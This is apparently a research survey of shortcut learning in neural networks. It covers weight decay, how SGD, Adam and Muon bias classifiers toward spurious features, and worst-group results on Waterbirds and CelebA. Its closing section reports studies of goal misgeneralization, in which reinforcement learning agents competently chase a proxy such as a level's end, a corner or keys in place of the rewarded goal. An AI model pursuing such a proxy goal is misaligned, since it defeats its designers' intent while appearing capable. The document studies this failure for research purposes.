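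Runs with a ResNet-18 support the framework somewhat better. Without normalization layers, clean accuracy was 60.0%, 69.8% and 49.5% at weight decays of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. With batch normalization, it was 73.9%, 78.1% and 74.7%. The middle value was best in both cases, but moderate weight decay often helps networks for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. With group normalization, which normalizes each image separately, the norm at a weight decay of 0.1 fell about as much as with batch normalization (67% against 66%), yet clean accuracy was only 50.5%. The comparison of normalization methods used only one random seed. The preprint concludes that a falling norm is necessary but not sufficient, though the weak-decay runs cast doubt on whether it is necessary.

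On Waterbirds, no switch occurred. Worst-group accuracy stayed between 7.2% and 9.3% at every weight decay from 0.0001 to 1, far below the roughly 70% that Puli and colleagues got from ordinary training of a pretrained network. The preprint's small network, trained from scratch for 100 epochs, may never have learned to recognize the birds well enough for a switch to be possible. On CelebA, with smiling as the label and blond hair as the shortcut, worst-group accuracy was 89.1% under weak decay, 88.0% under medium and 87.0% under strong. The preprint presents this ordering as a confirmed prediction, although stronger decay slightly lowered worst-group accuracy.

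The preprint explains both results by saying that the shortcut and stable solutions on these datasets do not differ clearly in norm. That may be true, but the preprint leaves calculating norm ratios from the task itself to future work, so its framework can't yet predict which datasets should show a switch. No independent group appears to have replicated the image experiments, and the original group's follow-up on the weight norm returned to modular arithmetic and sparse parity. A direct test would start from a network that relies on the border and has memorized the exceptions, continue training it at several strengths of weight decay, and track its accuracy on photographs with the wrong border.

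## The same data trained with SGD, with Adam and with large learning rates

The classifier with the largest normalized margin depends on how we measure the length of the weights. So far we have used Euclidean length because it is the one that matters for gradient descent. Other optimizers correspond to other lengths and approach different classifiers on the same data.

*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) derives three update rules by taking the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of length 1, with length measured in three ways. With Euclidean length, the rule is gradient descent with a normalized step. With the max norm, which is the size of the largest entry, the rule is *sign descent*, which moves every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. With the spectral norm, which is the largest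 singular value of a matrix, the step keeps the singular directions of the gradient but sets all its nonzero singular values to 1. *Muon*, a recent optimizer for large networks, approximates this spectral step and adds momentum. In an experiment with a linear model, each rule approached the largest margin relative to its own norm.

In the earlier example with two perfectly predictive features of strengths 3 and 1, gradient descent makes the shortcut contribute nine times as much as the stable feature. Sign descent gives both features the same weight, so the shortcut contributes three times as much. Reversing the shortcut changes a training margin of 5 to −2.5 under sign descent and −4 under gradient descent, so both predictions are wrong. If the stable feature is the stronger one, sign descent is the worse choice, because it lowers that feature's share of the output from 90% to 75%. Spectral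 descent gives the same 9-to-1 ratio as gradient descent here, because a classifier with one output has a single row of weights, and the spectral norm of a single row is its Euclidean length.

In the four-point dataset, the maximum-margin solution gives the shortcut zero weight under all three norms, but sign descent approaches that solution much faster than gradient descent. Under sign descent, the stable weight grows by a full step at each update instead of logarithmically, while the shortcut's contribution still settles near 1.1 for q = 0.1. With steps of 0.001, the shortcut contributes 0.11 times as much as the stable feature after 10,000 steps. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 takes about 37 million steps to reach that ratio.

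But the max norm does not discourage memorization. In the dataset with 10,000 noise features and 1,000 examples, a noise weight does not increase the norm unless it exceeds the largest weight already in use. The max-norm solution therefore uses nearly all of the noise features at full size. The shortcut contributes 10 times as much as the stable feature, down from 20 under the Euclidean norm, but on new examples the noise is much larger than both contributions. By a rough calculation, the classifier gets about 54% of new majority examples and 46% of new minority examples right.

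### When Adam behaves like sign descent

Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, plus a small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸. If the gradient g changes little over the averaging period, the step is about

η·g / (|g| + ε),

where η is the learning rate. This is a sign step when |g| is much larger than ε and an ordinary gradient step, scaled by 1/ε, when |g| is much smaller.

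Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that a linear classifier trained on separable data using Adam with ε = 0 converges to the maximum max-norm margin. The proof requires full-batch gradients, a learning rate that decays to zero but not too quickly, and squared gradients that are averaged over at least as long a period as the gradients. If the learning rate at step t falls like t^(−a) with a below 1, the gap to the maximum margin shrinks like a power of t. Earlier work had shown that Adam with a positive ε eventually approaches the maximum Euclidean margin solution, but Zhang and colleagues argue that few practical runs last long enough for ε to matter.

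Fan and Szepesvári (2026) reconcile the two results in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*. When Adam's ε is small, the classifier first comes close to the maximum max-norm margin and is still close to it when the updates become gradient-like. For learning rates that fall like t^(−a), with a between 1/3 and 1, the updates become gradient-like after a number of steps that grows like a power of log(1/ε). Getting clearly closer to the Euclidean solution takes far more steps, growing like a power of 1/ε.

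In the 3-to-1 example, this late change moves the ratio from 3 toward 9, which strengthens the shortcut. With ε = 10⁻⁸, the updates become gradient-like at a training margin of about 18. At a learning rate of 0.001, ten billion further steps would raise the ratio only to about 4.7, so nobody would see the effect in practice.

Batch size can also change which solution Adam converges to. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, using one example per step, converges to the Euclidean solution instead of the max-norm one. Signum, which takes the sign of the averaged gradient, approaches the max-norm solution at any batch size. Results about sign descent are therefore only a rough guide to Adam with small batches.

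### Adam and SGD in networks

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares the optimizers on data similar to those in Shah and colleagues' theorem. Negative examples form one Gaussian cloud on the left of a plane, and positive examples form two on the right, one above the other. The best boundary bends around the negative cloud. As in that theorem, opposing contributions to the gradient of a hidden unit's vertical weight mostly cancel, so the horizontal weight dominates under gradient descent. Sign descent uses only the sign of the gradient, so it moves both weights by the same amount.

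In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, gradient descent with very small steps provably turns every unit to the horizontal and produces a straight boundary. Under sign descent, the units with positive output weights end up pointing diagonally, which bends the boundary. The proof uses a linear loss, so every example has the same weight in the gradient however large its margin is. This rules out gradient starvation and leaves no late phase to analyse. Margin theory would not distinguish the optimizers either, because in a separable version of the data both the straight and the bent boundary satisfy the KKT conditions, under both the Euclidean norm and the max norm.

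With the logistic loss and 5,000 examples, Adam again learned a bent boundary and gradient descent did not, but Adam's test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher. Using batches of 50 made Adam's boundary straighter, but it was still more bent than SGD's.

This dataset has no shortcut, because both coordinates remain valid on new data. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues tested a shortcut using Boolean data from Qiu and colleagues. The stable feature was a staircase function of 8 bits, the shortcut was a single bit with q = 0.1, and the other 41 bits were random. They trained a network with 20 units per layer on 10,000 fixed examples for 80,000 epochs, choosing the best of several learning rates for each optimizer. They probed the last hidden layer for each feature and measured the correlation between prediction and feature, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

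The table gives averages over five runs at the end of training, for four kinds of initial weights.

| Initial weights | SGD accuracy | SGD stable probe | SGD shortcut probe | Adam accuracy | Adam stable probe | Adam shortcut probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 95.5% | 0.75 | 0.49 | 99.0% | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Normal | 89.5% | 0.51 | 0.81 | 99.2% | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Normal, scaled by 0.1 | 96.1% | 0.81 | 0.76 | 99.2% | 0.95 | 0.36 |
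| Normal, scaled by 0.01 | 95.0% | 0.75 | 0.95 | 99.3% | 0.96 | 0.30 |

Adam did better than SGD with every initialization, and its results varied little. With SGD, how much of the shortcut the network kept depended heavily on the initial weights. The lowest SGD accuracy, 89.5%, is about what a network would get by using only the shortcut bit if the test data had the same minority share as the training data.

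The networks trained with SGD and Adam both learned the shortcut early. To compare them at the same stage, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues also measured them at the lowest training loss that both reached. With normal initial weights, Adam's shortcut probe fell from 0.36 at that point to 0.20 by the end of training, while its stable probe rose from 0.87 to 0.95. SGD's shortcut probe barely moved, from 0.78 to 0.81, and its stable probe stayed at 0.51. Longer training therefore displaced the shortcut from Adam's hidden layers but not from SGD's.

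The network's small size may have helped. With roughly 1,500 weights, it probably could not memorize most of the approximately 1,000 minority examples, so errors on them would keep pushing it toward the stable feature. It may also have had to reuse the units that encoded the shortcut.

In a larger network trained on images, Adam's advantage over SGD was mostly in the representation it learned. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for up to 500 epochs on Shah and colleagues' images, which pair a digit with a vehicle, with the digit as the shortcut. At q = 0.05, worst-group accuracy was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. Refitting the last layer on balanced data raised these to 71.0% and 84.7%, so both networks' representations contained much more information about the vehicles than their original last layers used.

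They also fine-tuned pretrained networks on standard datasets. On Waterbirds and CelebA, Adam's worst-group accuracy was 1.5 and 0.6 points higher than SGD's, less than the spread between runs. The gains were larger on text datasets. Worst-group accuracy rose from 54.4% with SGD to 67.2% with Adam on MultiNLI, where negation words are a shortcut for contradiction between two sentences, and from 43.7% to 69.6% on CivilComments. But average accuracy on CivilComments also rose by almost 11 points, so part of that gain is probably because SGD trained the language model poorly overall.

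### Why Adam did not help on the two moons

In the two-moons experiment, by contrast, the boundary stayed straight with Adam, most likely because the separable moons contain no exceptions that would keep changing the weights, whereas the Gaussian clouds overlap and the Boolean shortcut is wrong on one example in ten. The results on the image pairs fit this explanation. When Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues reduced q from 0.05 to 0.01, Adam's advantage in worst-group accuracy fell from 13 points to 0.2.

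Exceptions can't be the whole explanation, because Adam also helped with a shortcut that had none. In that experiment, images of the digit 0 had a small red patch in the corner, and images of 1 and 2 had a green one. When the test images had the opposite patch colour, a network trained with SGD scored 66.6% and one trained with Adam scored 86%.

The digit's shape is spread over many pixels, most of which predict the label only weakly. Sign descent gives these pixels as much weight as the patch's pixels, while gradient descent weights them by how predictive they are. On the moons, each feature is a single coordinate, so sign descent gives the stable feature no such advantage. The Gaussian runs also used very small initial weights, fixed output weights and unusually long averaging periods in Adam, any of which could have contributed to the difference.

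### Muon

Muon's spectral step is meant to learn strong and weak directions at the same speed. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues prove this for a linear model with the squared loss and Gaussian classes whose centres are at right angles. In the earlier case of two clouds with 95% and 5% of the examples, gradient descent brings the weights for the common class to 90% of their final values at time 2.3 and those for the rare class at time 26, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Spectral descent reaches the final values at 0.96 for the common class and 0.56 for the rare one. Both methods end at the same weights, so in this model the advantage of spectral descent disappears with enough training.

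Their experiments with shortcuts show a similar pattern. On coloured digits with q = 0.01, Muon improved on the minority much earlier than momentum versions of gradient descent and sign descent. On the image pairs, Muon stayed ahead of SGD throughout, but Adam eventually did about as well as Muon. Muon also had higher worst-group accuracy than SGD on MultiNLI and CelebA. Adam did slightly better than Muon on MultiNLI and about as well on CelebA after more epochs. An optimizer can therefore get these gains without treating the data's directions equally.

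Learning features at equal speed can also be harmful. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added one bright pixel to each handwritten digit, at a position that revealed the label. The network trained with SGD relied almost entirely on the digit's shape until its accuracy on images without the pixel peaked, then began to use the pixel too. Longer training therefore increased its reliance on the shortcut, which was the weaker feature here. The network trained with Muon learned both features from the start. When the pixel and the digit disagreed at the end of training, the SGD-trained network usually followed the digit, while the Muon-trained network more often followed the pixel.

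SGD also beat Adam in this setting. As Dragutinović and colleagues made the pixel brighter, Muon overtook SGD in peak accuracy on images without the pixel. This matches the 3-to-1 example, where evening out the weights helps only if the shortcut is the stronger feature.

### Large learning rates

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate between runs while keeping the optimizer fixed. Their datasets included Boolean parities and digit–photograph pairs with q = 0.1, and coloured digits and pairs of digits with q = 0.025. In most runs they used SGD with a constant learning rate and no weight decay, and stopped training once the network classified every training example correctly.

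Higher learning rates gave higher accuracy on balanced test data across these datasets and several architectures, up to the point where training became unstable. The hidden layers also responded more to the stable features. In a pretrained transformer trained with AdamW, worst-group accuracy on CelebA also rose with the learning rate. The main plots rescale each measure to its own range, so they show that the direction is consistent but not how large the gain is. Most runs stopped at 100% training accuracy, so they compare ways of reaching the late phase and do not test what happens during it.

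Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to confident errors on minority examples. Networks learn the shortcut first at any learning rate, but large learning rates make their outputs grow quickly. As the outputs of a network that follows the shortcut grow, its loss on each minority example rises in proportion, while its loss on each majority example shrinks exponentially. In the example with 950 majority and 50 minority photographs, margins of 4 on the majority and −4 on the minority make the minority's total loss about 12 times the majority's. At margins of 8 and −8, it is about 1,260 times as large.

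Small steps would not normally produce such margins from the shortcut alone, because the two groups' forces balance at a margin of about 2.9 when q = 0.05. Large steps can overshoot this balance. But the ratio of losses exaggerates the effect on the weights. A minority example's force can't exceed 1, so moving the minority's margin from −4 to −8 raises its total force only from 49 to 50. The majority's opposing force changes more, falling from 17 to 0.3, which leaves almost nothing to maintain the shortcut. In a deep network, larger weights can also amplify the resulting gradient.

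In a ResNet-18, accuracy on balanced test data correlated strongly with the peak share of a batch's loss that came from minority examples during training, as the explanation predicts. But a higher learning rate could raise both independently. A stronger test would cap the loss on minority examples while keeping the learning rate high, and check whether the network still stopped relying on the shortcut.

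## Waterbirds and CelebA under longer training

Researchers usually test remedies for shortcuts on Waterbirds and CelebA, but their figures for ordinary training differ widely. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the network does worst) ranges from 60.0% to 85.5% in well-known papers. Although these runs weren't designed to study longer training, comparing them gives some idea of what it does to a shortcut in photographs.

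Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto oceans, lakes or forests (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). They put 95% of each kind of bird on a matching background, so q = 0.05. The training group sizes below come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021). Its Waterbirds rows swap both the bird names and the backgrounds, so they are corrected here.

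| Waterbirds group | Images | CelebA group | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | Non-blond women | 71,629 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | Non-blond men | 66,874 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | Blond women | 22,880 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | Blond men | 1,387 |

CelebA, where gender is the shortcut for hair colour, has no single q. A rule that calls women blond and men non-blond would be wrong on 45% of the images, because most of the women aren't blond. Gender is informative mainly for men, of whom only 2.0% are blond. The shortcut therefore counts against predicting blond hair for men, so blond men are the group most likely to be misclassified.

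Average accuracy barely reflects these failures, because waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set and researchers usually weight the test groups by their training shares when averaging. A network can score 97% on average and 60% on its worst group.

### One epoch compared with hundreds

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with ordinary training and with group DRO, which puts extra weight on groups with a high loss. They stopped some runs after one epoch and ran others for 300 epochs on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA, by which time the networks classified at least 99.9% of every training group correctly. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent.

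| Training | Waterbirds, 1 epoch | Waterbirds, 300 epochs | CelebA, 1 epoch | CelebA, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.7 | 60.0 | 25.0 | 41.1 |
| Group DRO | 86.0 | 76.9 | 88.3 | 41.1 |

Longer training raised accuracy on the worst group under ordinary training and lowered it under group DRO. After one epoch of ordinary training, the Waterbirds network misclassified nearly every bird in its worst group, and its errors on minority-group training examples could then push it to rely on the bird's shape. The table compares only two points in time, so it is unclear how much of the later gain came after the network had stopped making training errors.

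The decline under group DRO looks like the fading effect of loss weights that Byrd and Lipton observed. On CelebA, group DRO lost all its advantage and ended at the same 41.1% as ordinary training. On Waterbirds it kept part of its advantage, perhaps because the run was too short for the weights to lose all their effect. The common advice to stop early to protect minority groups therefore applies best to training that already favours those groups.

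The effect of strong weight decay also depended on the objective. With a penalty 10,000 times the default on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA, the networks could no longer fit every training example. Group DRO then reached worst-group accuracies of 84.6% and 86.7%, far higher than without the strong penalty. Ordinary training fell to 21.3% and 37.8%, because the easiest way to keep the average loss low was to fit the smallest group poorly. Even its training accuracy on that group was only 35.7% on Waterbirds and 40.4% on CelebA.

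Idrissi and colleagues trained for longer, 360 epochs on Waterbirds and 60 on CelebA, and tried 50 combinations of settings for each method. They chose the settings and the epoch by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group, in percent, and the average epoch at which the best setting peaked.

| Method | Waterbirds | Peak epoch | CelebA | Peak epoch |
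|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5 | 257 | 79.7 | 40 |
| Sampling the groups equally often | 87.6 | 3 | 84.3 | 6 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 6 | 86.9 | 15 |
| Removing majority examples | 89.1 | 175 | 85.6 | 8 |

As the linear theory predicts, results with equal sampling and group DRO peaked early and then declined, whereas results with majority examples removed stayed stable throughout training.

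Ordinary training peaked late on both datasets, but this doesn't prove that it improved steadily, since a flat, noisy curve can also peak at epoch 257. Idrissi and colleagues also found that when they allowed only weak weight decay and no early stopping, ordinary training lost an average of 9.4 points across these two datasets and two text datasets. Training with majority examples removed lost 1.5 points under the same restriction. The restriction changes both weight decay and stopping time, so the 9.4-point loss can't be attributed to longer training alone.

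Idrissi and colleagues suggest that equal sampling works at first because it resembles removing majority examples. In CelebA, equal sampling draws each blond man about 29 times per epoch and misses more than half of the non-blond women. They say that their best CelebA network had seen only 44% of the majority examples, but that is roughly the share seen after one epoch. By epoch 6, when the best setting peaked, the network would have seen about 97%. The resemblance can therefore explain the advantage in the first epoch or so, but probably not all of it.

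The rise in the ordinary baseline from 60.0% to 85.5% on Waterbirds has several possible causes. Stopping at the best epoch isn't enough to explain it, because Sagawa and colleagues did this while also tuning weight decay and reached only 63.7%. The best ordinary run of Idrissi and colleagues used batches of 4 instead of 128, which makes the steps noisier and may act somewhat like a larger learning rate. Its number of steps times the learning rate was also larger, at about 31 compared with 11. On CelebA, the two groups got opposite results from similar weight decay, since the best ordinary run of Idrissi and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 with a learning rate ten times as high.

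Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, tracked the contributions of bird and background separately. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and, every few epochs, gave it three versions of each training image of a landbird on land: the full image, the bird alone and the background alone. The output for the background settled much sooner than the output for the bird. Similarly, in the four-point dataset, the shortcut's contribution levels off while the stable feature's keeps growing. The Waterbirds measurements cover only majority examples from the training set, so they are weak evidence about errors on new minority examples. In the same paper, ordinary training with balanced classes reached 81.2% accuracy on the worst group, close to the tuned figure from 2021 and far above the 60.0% baseline in older comparisons.

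### Memorized examples and changed features

The late decline under group DRO could have two explanations. The network might memorize the minority training examples, so that their errors no longer push it to use the stable feature. Or its hidden layers might come to carry less information about the bird or the hair.

All the networks trained to convergence fit the smallest training group almost perfectly but misclassified many new examples from it, which is a sign of memorization. Some of this gap remained even with strong weight decay. In one Waterbirds network trained with group DRO, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n to the loss of each group, where n is its number of training examples. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on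 land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives more weight to the smaller group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

That gap could still arise if the hidden layers had lost the stable feature. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* kept the hidden layers fixed in one experiment. It passed the Waterbirds images through a pretrained network and then a layer of random ReLU units, and trained only a linear classifier on top, with extra weight on the minority. With 90 random units, the classifier couldn't fit all the training images, and its worst-group test error was 26.6%. With enough units to fit every image, the error was at least 42.4%. Fitting the training set completely can therefore reduce accuracy on the minority even when the features stay fixed.

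The experiment varied model size, not training length, so it shows that memorization can cause such a decline but not that it caused the one under group DRO. Removing majority examples gives the memorization explanation some further support. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, whereas large networks trained on all the images with loss weights had worst-group errors above 60%. The large networks could memorize in both cases, but with balanced groups, relying on gender no longer reduced how much they had to memorize.

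### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) provide evidence about the features themselves in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They train a network in the ordinary way, discard its last layer and fit a new one by logistic regression on a small dataset from the validation set, with equal numbers from each group. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights can remove unneeded features from the new layer. They average ten fits on different random subsets.

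On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, and on CelebA from 46.9% to 88.3%. Group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set, had reached 91.4% and 88.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell by about 4 points on both datasets because the shortcut helps on data distributed like the training set.

The hidden layers were never trained on balanced data, so they must already have encoded the bird and the hair well enough. But part of the Waterbirds gain probably comes from new examples. The validation set splits each kind of bird evenly between the backgrounds, so it has roughly 140 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues found that refitting the last layer on training images worked considerably less well. Memorization would explain this, because the hidden layers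 may already separate the minority training images by their individual details, so the new last layer could classify them without relying much on the bird.

A second test, which needs no refitting, replaces the test backgrounds with uniform grey. Kirichenko and colleagues ran it on networks trained on versions of Waterbirds with different minority shares. The figures are worst-group accuracies in percent.

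| Minority share q in training | Test images with backgrounds | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 0.05 | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 0 | 38.4 | 94.0 |

Even the network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background recognized birds almost as well as the network trained on balanced data. When the background conflicted with the bird, it often contributed more to the output than the bird did. Kirichenko and colleagues also report that the network's output for a full image is close to the sum of its outputs for the bird and for the background. The two-weight classifier, whose margin is w + a or w − a, is therefore a reasonable first description of this much larger network.

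These results refute a strong reading of gradient starvation, that the network never learns the starved feature, but they are compatible with the theory in *Gradient Starvation*. That paper defines starvation by how the network's output responds to a feature. On Waterbirds, the output can respond too weakly to the bird even when the hidden layers represent it well.

Pretraining limits this argument. ImageNet contains many birds, so the network could recognize them before it was trained on Waterbirds, and fine-tuning only had to preserve that ability. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained a ResNet-20 from random weights on pairs of images, with a handwritten 0 or 1 as the shortcut. For q = 0.01 and q = 0.05, a refitted last layer recovered the stable feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. At q = 0, the original networks scored 0% on the worst group. Refitting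 still gave high accuracy when the stable feature was a second digit or an item of clothing, but not when it was a photograph of a car or a truck. Starvation can therefore impair the representation too, if the shortcut is perfect and much simpler than the stable feature.

Refitting the last layer also had limited success when Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet network classify by shape instead of texture. On images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, the original network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on images stripped of their usual texture raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images gave 81.4%. The original network's hidden layers contained some unused information about shape, but far less than a network can learn.

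Other findings suggest that much of the difference between training methods lies in the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues summarize a follow-up by Izmailov and colleagues (2022), which used the same refitting procedure to compare hidden layers and found that the features from ordinary training were highly competitive with those from group DRO. A change in the features is therefore a less likely cause of group DRO's late decline, although refitting the last layer of the same network at its peak and after its decline would test this more directly.

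Qiu and colleagues found that refitting helped most early in training. This would make sense if the network relies more on the stable feature later on, leaving less for refitting to correct. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined medical data and concluded that networks with a refitted last layer remain susceptible to spurious correlations, even though the method can raise worst-group accuracy.

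### Finding the minority from early mistakes

Balancing the data or refitting on balanced data requires knowing which examples belong to the minority. If a network learns the shortcut first, its early mistakes can be used to identify them. *Just Train Twice* (Liu et al., 2021) trains an ordinary network for a limited number of epochs and records the training examples the network misclassifies. It then trains a second network on a dataset that repeats those examples many times.

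Kirichenko and colleagues list 86.7% for Just Train Twice on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, well above their figures for ordinary training. The advantage disappeared on both datasets when Idrissi and colleagues tuned the two methods equally. Just Train Twice reached 85.6% on Waterbirds and 75.6% on CelebA, compared with 85.5% and 79.7% for ordinary training, although it still gained 6.5 points on CivilComments. Since Just Train Twice only repeats examples, its effect on the second network should also fade during long training, as with other loss weights.

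The method's tuned 85.5% on Waterbirds also depends on having group labels in the validation set to choose its settings. Without those labels, its worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 19.7 points across the four datasets that Idrissi and colleagues used, compared with 15.6 points for ordinary training.

Fazla and Hashemi use early learning to remove examples instead of repeating them. Their method has four steps:

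1. Train one network while giving more weight, after each epoch, to the examples with the lowest loss. This strengthens its reliance on the shortcut.
2. Freeze that network and add the logarithm of its predicted probabilities to the outputs of a second network during training. The second network then has to learn what the first one misses.
3. Average each example's loss over the epochs, separately for the two networks. A high average in the first network marks a likely minority example, and a high average in the second marks an example whose stable feature is hard to learn.
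4. Keep the likely minority examples, fill the remaining places with majority examples chosen by the second average, and train an ordinary network on this subset.

A memorization score measures how much a network's prediction on an example depends on having trained on that example. The average loss is a substitute that takes less compute. To check the second average, Fazla and Hashemi compared it with the average loss of a network trained on birds without backgrounds. On the 100 examples that were hardest for that network, the two sets of scores had a cosine similarity of 0.918.

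The final network reached 91.9% accuracy on the worst group with 10% of the Waterbirds training set, about 480 images. A random 10% gave 62.2%, and a random 10% balanced using group labels gave 92.7%. The method came within a point of the balanced subset without using group labels in training or validation. On coloured digits with q = 0.005, it raised worst-group accuracy from 56.6% to 83.4%. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%, a larger loss than from refitting the last layer. Fazla and Hashemi did not test the method on CelebA.

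Methods of this kind need a period in which the network has learned the shortcut but not yet the stable feature. Networks trained on the staircase data of Qiu and colleagues go through no such period, and repeating the examples that a network got wrong early on did not improve worst-group accuracy. The same happened on image pairs with a harder shortcut, but the approach identified the minority on parity data, where the shortcut is much simpler and the network learns it first. Qiu and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks favour such methods because the shortcuts in those benchmarks are unusually simple compared with the stable features. They tested Just Train Twice and a related method. The later method of Fazla and Hashemi also assumes that the network learns the shortcut before the stable feature.

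### Distance from the maximum margin

None of these runs is likely to have come close to a maximum-margin solution. Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds for 300 epochs, or about 11,400 steps, at a learning rate of 0.001. Multiplying steps by learning rate gives a training time t of about 11, or about 110 counting the tenfold effect of momentum. If the error in the direction of the weights falls like 1/log t, as in the linear theorem, halving it would require t to reach about 12,000, or some 33,000 epochs. The comparison is rough because a ResNet-50 isn't a linear classifier and its features have different scales, but the gap is large.

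Sagawa and colleagues kept the learning rate of their image networks fixed. Many training schedules lower it toward zero, and the weights can then stop changing direction long before they reach a limit, no matter how many epochs remain. Weight decay had little time to act, since at its default strength it would have shrunk the Waterbirds weights by only one or two percent over the whole run. The lack of a late switch to the bird's shape in these runs, or in the norm-hierarchy experiments, therefore doesn't rule one out.

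Pretrained weights already contain features for birds, faces and backgrounds, so fine-tuning at a small learning rate may mostly change how strongly the network uses them. A network that starts from small random weights has to learn those features first, and its early learning may restrict it more.

The groups that determine the results are also small. Sagawa and colleagues give a standard deviation of 3.7 points for an accuracy of 47.8% on CelebA's worst group, which implies a test group of about 180 people. Differences of a few points between epochs or methods can easily be due to chance. The rise from 6.7% to 60.0% on Waterbirds and the fall from 88.3% to 41.1% on CelebA are far too large to be due to chance.

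## Goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning agents

A classifier that relies on a shortcut gets some pictures wrong. A reinforcement learning agent, which tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn reward, can fail more consequentially by using its skills to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) call this *goal misgeneralization* in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent learns to pursue a *proxy*, something that coincides with the reward during training. In a new setting where the proxy no longer coincides with the reward, the agent still acts competently but earns little reward. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or acts at random.

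*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition to any learning system and adds the requirement that the system could achieve the intended goal in the new setting with a little further tuning. This is a different group from the one that built the slab datasets. In one of their examples, which involves no reinforcement learning, they showed the language model Gopher ten dialogues in which the computer asked for the values of two unknown variables before evaluating an expression. When they then asked Gopher to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked what 6 was.

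### The coin and the monsters

Langosco and colleagues modified CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels in which the agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and ran to the end, and larger shares reduced it further. Even an agent trained without such levels missed the coin slightly less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so it did not completely ignore the coin.

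Training examples that separate a proxy from the goal help less if following the proxy still earns almost as much reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, placing the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner. The agent kept heading for the corner unless the region was quite large. Most of these levels separated the cheese from the corner, but often by only a few squares, so heading for the corner still brought the agent close to the cheese.

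In the Monster Gridworld of Shah, Varma and colleagues, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. A shield protects the agent once and destroys the monster. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone. The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields loses little reward in that time. In the longer test, the 25-step agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and collected fewer apples as a result. The 100-step agent behaved almost exactly like the 200-step one. Episode length determined which situations the agent encountered, so the experiment tests the effect of more varied training data, not of longer training.

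### How much reward the proxy costs

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, provide the most direct evidence on training length. They built three maze games in which a mouse collects objects:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the reward is for reaching the cheese, and the proxy is the top left corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the reward is again for the cheese, and the proxy is a dish that usually has the cheese on it.
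- In Keys and Chests, the reward is for opening chests, each of which uses up a key, and the proxy is collecting keys. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, but the test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy also earns the maximum reward. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the maximum reward by more than C. Distinguishing levels correspond to the minority group, and their share of the training levels corresponds to q.

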